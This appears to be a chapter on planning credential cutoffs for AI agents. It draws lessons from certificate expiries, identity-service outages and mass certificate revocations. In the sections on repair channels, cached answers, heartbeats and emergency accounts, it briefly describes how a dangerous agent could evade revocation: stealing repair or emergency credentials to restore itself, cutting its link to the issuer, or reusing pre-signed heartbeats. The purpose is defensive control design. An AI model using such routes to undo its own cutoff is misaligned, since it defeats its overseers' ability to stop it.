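A company can check after a cutoff that its agent's work has stopped, but it needs to know beforehand what else will stop. Companies rarely withdraw a widely used credential just to find out, though many have in effect made an unplanned total cutoff by letting a certificate expire. Everything that relies on the certificate can then fail at once, often including systems whose owners didn't know about the dependency.

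Expiries are good evidence of what depends on a credential, but they differ from deliberate cutoffs. Nobody decides to let the certificate lapse, so no team is standing by, and the only warning is a date that people have forgotten or misunderstood. Expiries therefore probably exaggerate the confusion of the first few hours. They probably understate the difficulty of recovery, because the repair restores trust to everyone and no opponent is looking for another way in. After cutting off a dangerous agent, a company has to let harmless programs back in while keeping that agent out. Expiries may also exaggerate how many systems a revocation would stop, because software enforces expiry dates far more reliably than it checks for revocation.

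### Four certificates and what depended on them

| Incident | What expired | What stopped | How many people lost service | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2, December 2018 | A certificate inside Ericsson's network software | Mobile data, and at times calls and texts | All 25 million direct customers, plus customers of other operators on O2's network | Almost 23 hours |
| Firefox, May 2019 | The certificate behind nearly all add-on signatures | Most of over 15,000 add-ons | Millions | Under 9 hours to release a fix, then 6 to 12 more to reach most users |
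| Chromecast, March 2025 | Apparently a ten-year certificate | Casting to two older models | Google gave no figure | 5 to 8 days for most devices, 11 for those their owners had reset |
| Logitech, January 2026 | A certificate that two Mac apps needed to start | The apps that control mice, keyboards and other devices | Logitech gave no figure | About a day to publish a patch, which each user then had to install |

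O2, a British mobile operator, lost its data services at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018. The cause was an expired certificate in Ericsson software that manages the connections of phones moving around the network. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator Ofcom, Ericsson had built the certificate into the program itself and never told O2 that this was a risk. O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours.

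O2 took roughly another 11 hours to restore service. It brought data back gradually because the network might have failed again if every phone had reconnected at once, and the process disrupted some calls and texts. A cutoff plan should therefore account for how long the restart will take and its side effects.

Tech Monitor (2018) reported that the same fault hit operators in an estimated 11 countries. SoftBank in Japan was one of them, and IT-Online reported that its network was working again while engineers were still repairing O2's. The operators had no common owner, but Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced the fault to two versions of one product. Ofcom decided that O2 had broken no rules, because it couldn't feasibly have found the problem in advance. O2 could have missed this certificate even with a complete list of its own.

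Firefox add-ons, such as ad blockers and tab managers, each had their own certificate, but nearly all of them failed together when an *intermediate certificate* they depended on expired on 4 May 2019. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that Mozilla keeps its most trusted key, the *root*, offline. Every few years it uses the root to sign an intermediate certificate, which it then uses to sign the add-ons' certificates. A company that gives 1,000 agents separate certificates could have the same weakness if it signs them all with a single intermediate.

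Mozilla's staff knew the expiry date was coming and had already generated a replacement certificate, according to Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019). But the teams that ran the signing systems believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates on signing certificates. Since an earlier outage, Firefox had ignored the date on an add-on's own certificate, but it still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. Tracking the expiry date correctly would not have prevented the failure. Mozilla needed to test what Firefox would do after that date, and its *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) states that the test plan didn't cover this.

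Google never named the cause of the Chromecast failure in its updates, but Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) linked it to an intermediate certificate that expired on 9 March 2025, ten years after Google issued it. Some owners made things worse by trying a factory reset, because they then couldn't set up their devices again until a new version of the Google Home app reached everyone on 20 March (Google, 2025). Some Logitech users similarly lost their settings by uninstalling Logitech's app. After a deliberate cutoff, people who don't know what has happened may also try their own repairs, so the first message to them should include what not to do.

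### When the repair relies on the expired certificate

Repairs are hardest when the expired certificate also protects the channel for delivering the fix. Logitech had used its certificate to secure communication between processes on the user's Mac (Logitech, 2026). When it expired, neither the apps nor the updater could start. The version for computers without an internet connection failed as well. Logitech had a patch within about a day but no automatic way to install it, so every user had to find, download and run it. Users of an older version of macOS needed a separate repair tool.

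Mozilla had a similar problem, because the fastest way to change users' browsers was to send them an add-on, and Firefox was rejecting add-ons. Its engineers got around this in four steps:

1. They created a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the expired one, so that the signatures on existing add-ons would still match.
2. They wrote a repair add-on that would install the new certificate and make Firefox check every add-on again.
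3. They signed the repair add-on using the new certificate, so Firefox would accept it.
4. They sent it out through Normandy, a system that Mozilla normally used for research studies.

The plan was neat but slow to carry out. An engineer had to drive to the secure site that held the root key. The first few certificates weren't quite right, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla had also turned off its signing service as a precaution, so the team needed a workaround to sign the repair. The repair then didn't reach everyone through Normandy. People who had opted out of studies, everyone on Android and users behind certain company proxies had to wait for a new version of Firefox. Some users permanently lost data that their add-ons had stored.

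Chromecasts were easier to repair because most could still receive new firmware over the internet. Owners who hadn't reset their devices had, at most, to restart them.

The lesson for a company planning a cutoff is to keep a repair channel that doesn't depend on the credential it might revoke. Suppose the manufacturer revokes the intermediate certificate behind all its agents, and the program that installs new certificates proves its identity with a certificate from the same intermediate. No one can then restore the harmless agents without visiting each machine. The same problem arises if administrators have to sign in through an identity provider that is down.

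A separate repair channel creates a risk that Mozilla and Logitech didn't face. If the dangerous agent obtains the repair credential, it can issue itself a new identity. Keeping that credential offline prevents this, but then someone has to drive to it, as the Mozilla engineer did. The delay is probably worth accepting if someone has practised the procedure and more than one person can carry it out.

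### When the activity continues and the monitoring stops

An expired certificate can also disable monitoring without stopping the traffic being monitored. In 2017 attackers broke into Equifax, an American credit bureau, and stole the personal data of more than 100 million people. Equifax had equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic on its network, but a certificate the equipment needed had expired months before, so traffic passed through uninspected. The attackers worked unnoticed for more than two months, until staff replaced the certificate and saw suspicious traffic.

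O2's software stopped working when its certificate expired, whereas Equifax's inspection system failed open, letting traffic through uninspected. Customers complain within minutes when a failure cuts them off, but Equifax's expiry had no side effects visible from outside, so nobody complained and it lasted a long time.

Monitoring can also fail along with the service it records. On 27 July 2026, an expired certificate stopped Lucidworks, a search software company, from collecting data about users' activity for 65 minutes. According to Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026), the data that customers' systems sent during that time "are not recoverable".

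The final check on a cutoff relies on logs showing that no forbidden action took effect. If the logging system used the revoked certificate, the log would be empty whether or not the agent had stopped. The manufacturer can rule this out by sending a harmless, recognisable request through each gateway after the cutoff and confirming that it appears in the log. Alerts should also use a route that the cutoff doesn't affect.

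### Shorter lifetimes and automatic renewal

Web certificates are about to expire much more often. On 11 April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, agreed to cut their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Certificate authorities voted 25 to 0, with five abstentions, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour. Richard Hicks' *47 day certificates* sets out the three steps. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Each limit applies only to certificates issued on or after its start date.

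CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives several reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate records who controlled a web address on the day of issue, which can become outdated if the address changes hands. Certificate authorities sometimes make mistakes, and a short lifetime limits the damage. Above all, revocation depends on several parties who often don't act in time, while software enforces expiry dates "incredibly" reliably. If someone steals a certificate's key at a random moment and nobody revokes the certificate, it keeps working for an average of 199 days under the old lifetime limit and about 24 under the new one.

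The rule covers only publicly trusted certificates for servers on the internet, so it doesn't apply to certificates like those in Ericsson's software, Firefox's add-ons, the Chromecasts or Logitech's apps. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) separately cut the maximum lifetime of publicly trusted certificates for signing software from 39 months to 460 days. Certificates that a company issues for use inside its own products can still last ten years, and by then everyone who remembers them may have left.

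Shorter lifetimes make manual renewal impractical. The table shows the renewal work for a company that has 1,000 web certificates and renews each of them two-thirds of the way through its lifetime, leaving the final third as a safety margin.

| Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year | Days to notice and fix a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | About 1,400 | 133 |
| 200 days | About 2,700 | 67 |
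| 100 days | About 5,500 | 33 |
| 47 days | About 11,600 | 16 |

If one renewal in 500 failed and nobody noticed before the certificate expired, the company would have about three expiries a year under the old limit and 23 under the new one. Automation would have to reduce the failure rate to about one in 4,200 to keep the number at three. That seems achievable, since automatic renewal doesn't depend on someone remembering the date or being at work, but several recent outages began when automatic renewal stopped working without anyone noticing.

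In April 2026, the email forwarding company ImprovMX made a mistake when replacing the credential its certificate renewal program used. Renewals then failed silently for two to six weeks, according to ImprovMX's *Post Mortem* (2026). The mail server's certificate expired on 14 May, and many customers couldn't send email for about six hours. Staff first learned of the outage after more than five hours, from a report on why customers were leaving. Revoking one credential can cause another to fail weeks later, after everyone has stopped looking for side effects.

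An MIT professional education website went down for an hour on 3 June 2026 after the automatic renewal of its certificate failed. *MIX XPro Outage #7* (Patti, 2026) records that an alert arrived at the start, but 49 minutes passed before someone asked Claude to read the logs and diagnose the fault. The repair took another 11 minutes. Even a certificate authority has let certificates expire on its own test websites. Its incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2026) traces the lapse back to a new release of software it used to obtain them. The sites kept answering requests, so a monitor that only checked for a response would not have detected the problem, even though browsers were refusing to connect.

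Automatic renewal also depends on the issuer. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for almost two and a half hours on 8 May 2026 because of a problem with a new signing certificate, according to VPNCentral's *Let’s Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). An interruption of a few hours does little harm to a company whose certificate has 16 days left, as long as its renewal program tries again, but it would be far more serious for agents whose tokens last an hour.

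Automating certificate renewal probably lowers the risk of an outage for a company that also connects to each server from outside, as a customer would, and checks the expiry date of the certificate it is actually using. Shorter lifetimes could easily raise the risk for a company that installs a renewal program and forgets about it. The Forum describes automation as "not a panacea".

### How typical these failures are

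Only conspicuous failures reach the news. In a survey by DigiCert (2026), more than a third of organisations had suffered an outage from an expired certificate in the past year. Encryption Consulting cites two 2025 surveys of certificate-related outages of any kind, which found rates of 45% and 72%. These numbers are too far apart to give a reliable rate, and they come from companies that sell certificate management. But even the lowest suggests that most expiries never become public. Many are probably more like the one in APIYI's *Service Notice* (2026), where an expired certificate on a single server caused a partial outage of about 20 minutes.

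Smooth withdrawals of trust get even less attention. Browsers and other platforms planned to stop trusting an old DigiCert root certificate starting on 15 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) expected few of its customers to notice, because its services had already moved to newer certificates. Old certificates can evidently lose trust without a disaster when the people who rely on them have time to switch to new ones.

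The public record can also be wrong about causes. During a Microsoft 365 outage that began on 31 August 2026, some users saw an error message about an expired certificate, and headlines blamed a missed renewal. Everywan's *Six Microsoft 365 services went down together* traces how the story spread from that message. According to Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "core authentication configuration", and its public summary didn't mention an expired certificate.

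So a planner can't use the famous cases to estimate how much damage a typical withdrawal would do. They are more useful as a guide to where to look for unknown dependencies.

### Mapping dependencies before a cutoff

A company can look for these dependencies in advance, while it still has time to fix them:

1. **List every credential and what uses it.** The list should include each credential's issuer, expiry date and owner, and the programs that appear in its access logs. A year of logs will catch jobs that run only once a quarter. Suppliers should state in writing which certificates they have built into their products, since the customer may have no way to see them. Ofcom now expects British network operators to seek assurances about how their suppliers manage certificates.
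2. **Search for shared signing certificates.** Staff should trace each certificate up to the root and group together those that depend on the same intermediate. The size of each group shows how much would stop if someone revoked that intermediate or let it expire.
3. **Test a copy with the clock set forward.** Saint-Andre and Miller recommend this for finding out what software does after a certificate expires. It would probably have exposed Mozilla's mistaken assumption. It doesn't show how the software treats revocation, so the company should also try a credential that it has really revoked.
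4. **Withdraw the credential briefly.** Staff should suspend it if the issuer allows that, and otherwise block it at its enforcement points. They should begin with one agent at a quiet time, warn the people who might lose service, and use a copy wherever a failure could injure someone.
5. **Practise the repair before ending the trial.** With the original credential still blocked, staff should try to deliver a replacement, restore service in groups and confirm that the logs kept recording.

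A trial can be too short to reveal most side effects. Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, so withdrawing the intermediate certificate for one hour would have affected only about 4% of users. If a company stops renewing 60-minute tokens for 15 minutes, only about a quarter of its agents will lose access. The trial has to last longer than any token or stored answer remains valid, or staff have to clear those first. It will still miss a program that runs once a month, so the logs are also necessary.

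Suppose the manufacturer blocks the purchasing assistant's certificate for two hours on a quiet morning. The warehouse can no longer print delivery labels, because years ago someone copied the certificate onto the label server to save time. The manufacturer ends the trial, gives the label server a certificate from a different intermediate CA, and tries again the following week.

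## Planning for failure of the identity service itself

Nearly all the manufacturer's agents depend on one service, the company's identity provider. Administrators use it to disable an agent, and agents use it to get the tokens they need for ordinary work. When it fails, administrators may be unable to cut off an agent that can still act, or every agent may lose access even though no one ordered a cutoff. Both can happen at once, as when harmless agents stop because their tokens expire, while a dangerous agent whose supplier token is valid for another day keeps ordering steel.

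### When administrators lose the off switch

On 21 July 2026, restarts of a database behind OpenAI's login system stopped some people from signing in to ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, where customers manage their keys. The two disruptions lasted about 22 and 10 minutes. According to OpenAI, people who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, and the restarts didn't directly affect programs calling its models. An agent with an API key could have kept working while its owner couldn't sign in to delete the key.

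Anthropic's customers had similar trouble on 2 March 2026. The company first found that its API was working and that the fault lay in Claude.ai and in logging in and out (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code*, 2026). More than an hour later, it found that some API methods had failed too. On 11 March, logging in and out failed in Claude Code, its coding agent, while the API kept working (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)*, 2026). Failed logouts matter for a cutoff because ending a login session is one way to revoke access.

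Stale permissions are harder to notice than a failed login. After a fault in March 2020, Google Cloud (2020) reported 3.5 hours of errors in its permission service and 14 hours of stale data, which kept disrupting administrative work on some services. A service that relies on stale permissions may keep accepting an agent after an administrator has withdrawn its access.

An outage can also keep administrators from activating their rights. Many companies use Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management to give administrators powerful rights only when they need them. In December 2025, customers' requests to the service began to fail at 8:05 a.m. UTC, and Microsoft didn't start a full incident response until 1:03 p.m., according to its *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025). An administrator who had to activate a right there before disabling an agent might have been unable to disable it.

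### Three outages that cut off everyone

**Google, 14 December 2020.** Google's User ID Service holds an identifier for every Google account and handles the tokens that keep people signed in. In October, Google registered it with a new system for allocating storage but left parts of the old system in place, and these wrongly reported that the service was using no storage. A grace period hid the mistake until December, when automated software cut the service's storage allowance. The database could no longer record changes, and its data soon became outdated. Google explained in its report, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), that the service rejects requests "for security reasons" when its data is outdated.

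Google's identity service failed closed, as designed, although nobody was attacking it. Every Google service that required signing in returned errors worldwide. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* gives the duration as 47 minutes, while Google's preliminary statement, reproduced in IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020), gave it as 50. Many of Google's own staff and tools ran into similar errors, which delayed its messages to customers.

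On 15 March 2021, Microsoft in effect revoked a signing key by mistake. Its identity service, Azure Active Directory (now Entra), signs tokens with private keys and publishes the matching public keys so that applications can check the signatures. An automated program removes old keys on a schedule. Turscak (2021) of Microsoft explained in *Notification* that the company had marked one key "retain" for a complex migration, but a bug made the program ignore the mark and remove the key. At 19:00 UTC, applications began to pick up the new list of keys and stopped trusting tokens signed with the removed key.

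The applications that lost sign-in included Teams, Office, Xbox Live, the Azure Portal and other companies' applications. Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, but applications still had to replace their stored copies of the incorrect list. The last storage services recovered at 09:25 the next morning, more than 12 hours after the fix. Microsoft had been adding protections against this kind of error since an outage the previous September. The first phase covered adding a key, but Microsoft had not yet added the protections for removing one.

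On 12 June 2025, Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota, crashed in every region. In May, Google had added a check that crashed the program if a policy record had certain blank fields. The region-by-region rollout didn't reveal the bug because no such record existed yet. One entered the database at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June and spread worldwide within seconds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report.

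Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished rolling out an off switch for the new check within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but the large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google first said the whole incident lasted three hours (TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025)). The failure also affected customers. Ventrata had errors in its online checkout and payments, and the software platform GitLab had outages or severe problems for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025). Google's status page was down too, so its first notice came about an hour late.

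A valid token would not have helped an agent in any of the three outages. Each fault stopped services from checking tokens or requests, so it also blocked agents that did not need to renew their tokens.

### Recent failures around AI services and software identities

On 25 July 2026 an incompatible settings update disrupted an internal OpenAI service that supports authentication. ChatGPT, the API Platform and Codex returned errors for about 51 minutes until engineers removed the update. OpenAI reported that a bug then stopped the engineers' block from working, so an automated system restored the update and caused another 34 minutes of errors. A cutoff could be reversed in a similar way if a program maintains a company's permissions from a stored list and restores a permission that an administrator has just withdrawn.

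An identity service outage can also disrupt users who are already signed in. A 29-minute failure on 19 August 2026 interrupted some existing ChatGPT conversations because the same OpenAI systems verify both sign-ins and later requests.

Microsoft had a longer failure on 2 and 3 February 2026 involving *managed identities*, which Azure gives to programs so that they don't have to store a key. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the failure disrupted many services in several regions, and some customers couldn't start or add virtual machines. Microsoft's later *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026) traces the start to a routine repair process and reports that the failure lasted just over 12 hours. For companies that run agents on Azure, this incident is probably a better warning than a ChatGPT login failure.

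An identity provider can also fail because one of its own suppliers does. OpenAthens, which many libraries use for sign-in, went down at 7:07 a.m. UK time on 20 October 2026 and blamed its cloud provider without naming it, according to Pingoru's *OpenAthens* (2026). Servers at one of Google's London sites had lost power seven minutes earlier, so the two outages may be connected, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

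### What short-lived tokens cost during an outage

Many outages stop token renewal while services still accept the tokens agents already have. In those cases, a token's lifetime largely determines how long an agent can keep working.

Suppose the issuer is down for D minutes, tokens last L minutes, and agents renew them only at expiry. If the tokens' ages are evenly spread, an agent has between zero and L minutes left when the outage starts. When D is no longer than L, a share D/L of the agents run out before the issuer returns, and these agents lose D/2 minutes on average. The average loss across all agents is therefore:

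D/L × D/2 = D²/(2L)

When D is longer than L, every agent runs out, after L/2 minutes on average. The average loss is then D − L/2.

| Length of outage | 5-minute tokens | 60-minute tokens | 24-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes lost | 0.8 | Almost none |
| 45 minutes | 42.5 | 17 | 0.7 |
| 2 hours | 117.5 | 90 | 5 |
| 12 hours | 717.5 | 690 | 180 |

Credentials that a company can cut off quickly also stop working quickly when the identity service is down. For 1,000 agents that each take 10 actions a minute, changing from 60-minute to 5-minute tokens blocks about 256,000 more ordinary actions in a 45-minute outage. By the earlier formula for actions after a revocation, the change also prevents 275,000 actions if the company has to cut off all 1,000 agents. If only one agent is dangerous, the shorter lifetime prevents 275 actions, but the outage still stops all 1,000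 agents.

Outages are also common. OpenAI alone reported at least seven login or authentication failures between August 2025 and December 2026, and one took about two and a half hours to fix (OpenAI's *Current and new users facing login issue* (2025)). Five-minute tokens therefore make sense for agents that can move money or change permissions, and longer ones for agents that can do little damage.

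Renewing early helps, but it has the same drawback. If agents replace their 60-minute tokens after 30 minutes, every token has at least half an hour left when an outage begins. A 45-minute outage then leaves each agent without a valid token for an average of under 4 minutes, instead of 17. But after a cutoff, the average token works for another 45 minutes instead of 30.

OpenAI made this trade during an outage on 28 August 2025, when a slow database caused about 69% of login and sign-up attempts to fail for roughly an hour. Engineers moved traffic elsewhere and extended access token lifetimes so that fewer users would need to renew, according to OpenAI (2025). This was a sensible fix, but any company that copies it should exclude agents under investigation and restore the normal lifetime afterwards.

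### Allowing or refusing requests that nobody can check

A service that can't check an agent's status has to weigh two mistakes. Let p be the chance that the company has revoked this agent, H the harm if the service wrongly allows the action, and C the cost of wrongly refusing it. Allowing the action is better when:

p × H < (1 − p) × C

Suppose one agent in 1,000 is under revocation. If wrongly allowing a stock query would cost $50 and wrongly refusing one would cost $1, the service should allow it, because the expected cost is 5 cents for allowing it and about $1 for refusing it. For a payment, the figures might be $40,000 and $20. The service should then refuse, because the expected cost is $40 for allowing the payment and about $20 for refusing it.

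| Action | What to do when the status is unknown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stock levels | Allow for a limited time | The harm is small, and the workshop needs the data |
| Reading customer records or confidential prices | Refuse | Nobody can take back a disclosure |
| Drafting an order | Allow, but hold the order for a later check | Staff can cancel it |
| Sending money or deleting records | Refuse | Reversal may be impossible |
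| Issuing tokens, starting sub-agents or changing permissions | Refuse | The new authority could outlast the outage |
| Running a machine that is dangerous to stop suddenly | Switch to a safe setting and call a person | Either answer could injure someone |

The chance p varies. An attacker who can block the status check can choose when the service has to decide without it, as the attacks on web browsers showed. A service that has already received a revocation should refuse that agent in every row except the last, whatever happens to the network. If the company has just ordered a cutoff that may not have reached everyone, services should refuse more requests than usual.

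After the June 2025 outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. Deochake, who designed the heartbeat credentials, argues that AI agents should fail closed by default because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm. The two are discussing different checks. A quota check that fails open may let a customer use more computing than its allowance, while a revocation check that fails open lets a banned agent back in. A company should run the two checks separately so that it can choose a different rule for each.

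The choice is especially stark with heartbeats because a service can't tell a stopped parent from a lost connection, so any extra time given to a healthy parent's sub-agents also goes to a revoked parent's. Deochake concedes that freezing legitimate agents after 40 seconds would be unacceptable for critical work, and suggests an optional grace period. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, each interval of grace adds 10 seconds to the revocation delay. Keeping agents running through a 45-minute network fault would take about 266 intervals, and a revocation could then also take 45 minutes.

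A parent can also sign some heartbeats in advance. In Deochake's simulation of random losses, a reserve of three heartbeats cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. These rates are a poor guide to how agents would fare in a real outage, because all the heartbeats would go missing together. A sub-agent holding signed heartbeats for the next half minute can also use them after the operator has stopped its parent, a drawback that Deochake plays down.

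### Backups, stored answers and separate regions

Microsoft introduced a Backup Authentication System for Entra in 2021. It stores tokens and runs on independent infrastructure with separate network paths, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The rollout had begun by the March 2021 outage, but the backup didn't help because it could only issue tokens, not validate them. Anyone buying such a backup should ask whether it does both. Every revocation must also reach the backup. If the backup still holds an approval from before the cutoff, it could let the agent back in, so the company should test a revoked credential on both the backup and the main system.

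Services can instead store the issuer's last answer and use it for longer when the issuer is down. For example, the stock database might normally check again after one minute but accept an answer up to an hour old if it gets no reply. Revocations then normally take effect within a minute, and an outage of nearly an hour does little harm. But an agent that can cut the connection to the issuer can keep using a revoked credential for up to an hour. Storing answers only briefly gives little protection. When Microsoft accidentally removed some of Entra's address records in February 2025, stored copies of the records delayed the failure by only five minutes. The incident lasted more than eight and a half hours, though Microsoft had fixed about 94% of the impact within two (Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025)).

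Separate regions can limit how far a fault spreads, provided they don't share the part that fails. Service Control ran separately in each region in June 2025, but all the regions received the same bad record. Google Cloud (2026) explained that the London power failure began at one of three sites, and that the other two then had trouble with the extra demand and with control systems that still tried to reach the first. Separation therefore requires spare capacity in each region, which costs money every day.

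Measures that prevent outages can also slow a cutoff. Google now plans to spread global data gradually, with time to detect errors, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. That would probably have contained the blank record, but if a revocation spreads region by region, a dangerous agent can keep working in the last region until the revocation arrives. A separate, fast channel that carries only revocations in a fixed format could avoid this delay. Software can check each message strictly before accepting it, and a cap on how many agents one message can disable would limit the damage from a mistake.

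### Getting in when the usual way in has failed

Facebook's staff lost access to their own repair tools on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres disconnected them all. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. That rule is reasonable when one site is faulty, but with every site disconnected, it made the whole company unreachable.

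According to Facebook (2021), engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS, which was down. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down and the equipment was hard to modify even for someone standing next to it. The engineer who wrote the account still considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

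A company planning a cutoff needs an *emergency account*, which lets a few people sign in without the main identity provider. Signing in to it shouldn't depend on the company's usual network or on a phone notification. On 5 December 2026, some ChatGPT users received these notifications late or not at all (OpenAI, *Delayed sign-in verification in ChatGPT*, 2026). The account also needs permanent rights, because the service that grants temporary ones may be down.

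A dangerous agent that obtained the account could undo its own cutoff, as it could with a repair credential for certificates. Staff can reduce this risk by keeping the credential on a hardware key in a safe that takes two people to open, and by sending an alert whenever anyone uses the credential. It's also better to have two accounts, one that can only disable agents and another that can restore them. Someone who stole the first could cause an outage but couldn't let a banned agent back in.

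The emergency account may be useless if the systems it controls are down, so the manufacturer should also know how to block the assistant at its model gateway, stop its server and phone the bank. It should keep these instructions on paper.

### Restarting without a second failure

When an identity provider recovers from an outage, every agent waiting for it may request a token at the same time. After a 45-minute outage, 750 of 1,000 agents with 60-minute tokens will be waiting. If each retries every second, the provider gets 750 requests a second, compared with about one every four seconds on a normal day.

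Retries of this kind prolonged a failure at OpenAI on 3 February 2026. A settings change broke logins at 12:12 p.m. Pacific time, and most regions recovered by 1:03. But according to OpenAI, repeated login attempts had overloaded other systems, including the one distributing the settings, and the last region didn't recover until 3:05. In Google's June 2025 outage, restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all read, and engineers had to limit how many could start at a time.

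The usual remedy is *randomised exponential backoff*. After each failure, a program doubles the longest time it might wait, up to a limit, and retries at a random moment within that time. With a limit of five minutes, the 750 agents would send about five requests a second in total. However, the average agent would reconnect about 100 seconds after the provider recovered. A *circuit breaker*, which OpenAI plans to add, stops all retries for a time after repeated failures.

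The surge can repeat, because agents that get new 60-minute tokens within the same few minutes will all need to renew them at about the same time an hour later. Issuing tokens with random lifetimes of, say, 50 to 70 minutes spreads the renewals out.

Before Facebook's restart, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff increased the load gradually, using their experience from "storm" drills in which they had taken a service or a whole region offline. None of these drills had covered losing the entire network.

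The manufacturer can run a smaller drill by blocking its own identity provider on a quiet morning, long enough for its tokens to expire. One person tries to disable a test agent through the emergency account while others check which services allow requests and which refuse them. Before reconnecting the agents in groups, staff should apply every revocation that built up during the outage. Otherwise the test agent, which has been retrying, may get a new token before the provider processes its revocation.

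## What happened when many credentials were revoked on purpose

Expired certificates and failed identity services cut people off by accident, but a company that deliberately revokes thousands of credentials has to decide how much damage to accept, often while customers plead for more time. The best-documented cases come from certificate authorities, because they have public deadlines and must publish a report when they miss one.

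### Twenty-four hours or five days

The deadlines come from the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, the common rules for publicly trusted web certificates. Until 2018, an authority had 24 hours to revoke a certificate after identifying any of 15 problems, according to the Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018). The ballot extended the limit to five days for problems that posed no immediate threat. The 24-hour limit still applies if, for example, someone has stolen the private key, or the authority can't rely on its check of who controls the web address. An authority has five days for most other rule violations, including violations of its own rules.

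Browser makers don't grant exceptions, but their main sanction, to stop trusting an authority altogether, is drastic. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would do this to Entrust. Many of Entrust's failures involved late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

### Waiting for customers to replace their certificates

In the summer of 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers moved to reject every certificate DigiNotar had issued. The Dutch state also used DigiNotar certificates, and most government websites nearly went offline, according to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011).

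Microsoft offered its update to customers worldwide but held it back in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The minister responsible, Piet Hein Donner, was particularly worried about computers that exchange data automatically. CIO reported that the government planned to replace its website certificates by that Saturday but needed longer for these machine connections. AI agents use the same kind of connection, with no person watching who could notice a warning and find another way.

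SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* points out that possibly compromised transactions between citizens and the government could continue during the extra week. Even during a real attack, the people in charge postponed revocation because they hadn't replaced their own credentials.

Let's Encrypt had far more certificates to revoke in 2020, but the danger was much smaller. On 29 February it discovered that its software sometimes failed to recheck whether the owner of a web address had barred it from issuing certificates for that address. The bug affected about 3 million certificates, roughly a million of which duplicated others, according to Let's Encrypt (2020). The deadline for revoking them was 03:00 UTC on 5 March.

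The authority asked for an exemption because misuse was very unlikely, according to Aas's incident report, *Let's Encrypt* (2020). Mozilla refused, replying that each authority must decide for itself whether revoking on time would do more harm than revoking late.

By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 of the certificates (56%), nearly all because their owners had already replaced them. It gave priority to 445 whose owners currently barred it from issuing certificates, since those were the most likely to have been issued wrongly. It left the other 1,336,893 working, and its scans found that 65% of these were still in use.

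Its main argument for waiting was that seeing many error pages would teach people bad habits. At the time, the top search result for Firefox's revocation error gave instructions for turning off the check, and few people who did so would have turned it back on. Helme (2020) noted that revocation didn't work against an attacker who controlled the user's network, while people who weren't under attack would see the errors. Revoking everything on time would therefore have hurt mostly legitimate websites.

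Let's Encrypt staff checked twice a week for newly replaced certificates and revoked those. By 11 May, 92,887 certificates were left. Let's Encrypt had projected that 432,238 would be left by then if it just let them expire. The last were gone on 29 May.

DigiCert had to revoke only 83,267 web certificates in July 2024, but it had just 24 hours to do it. It had left an underscore out of a random value that customers publish to prove they control a web address. *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's incident report, shows that the company lost time before it started counting the 24 hours. DigiCert reported the fault publicly at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but didn't notify customers until 22:36. The only team with access to the right data hadn't been readily available.

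The next day Alegeus, whose websites give people access to healthcare accounts, asked a federal court in Utah to block the revocation. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) reports that Alegeus argued that millions of people would suffer, that DigiCert had made the mistake, and that a week's delay would harm nobody. The obvious reply is that customers have to accept immediate revocation when the rules require it, but the court didn't have all the contract documents. It granted a temporary order about an hour after Alegeus filed, before DigiCert could respond.

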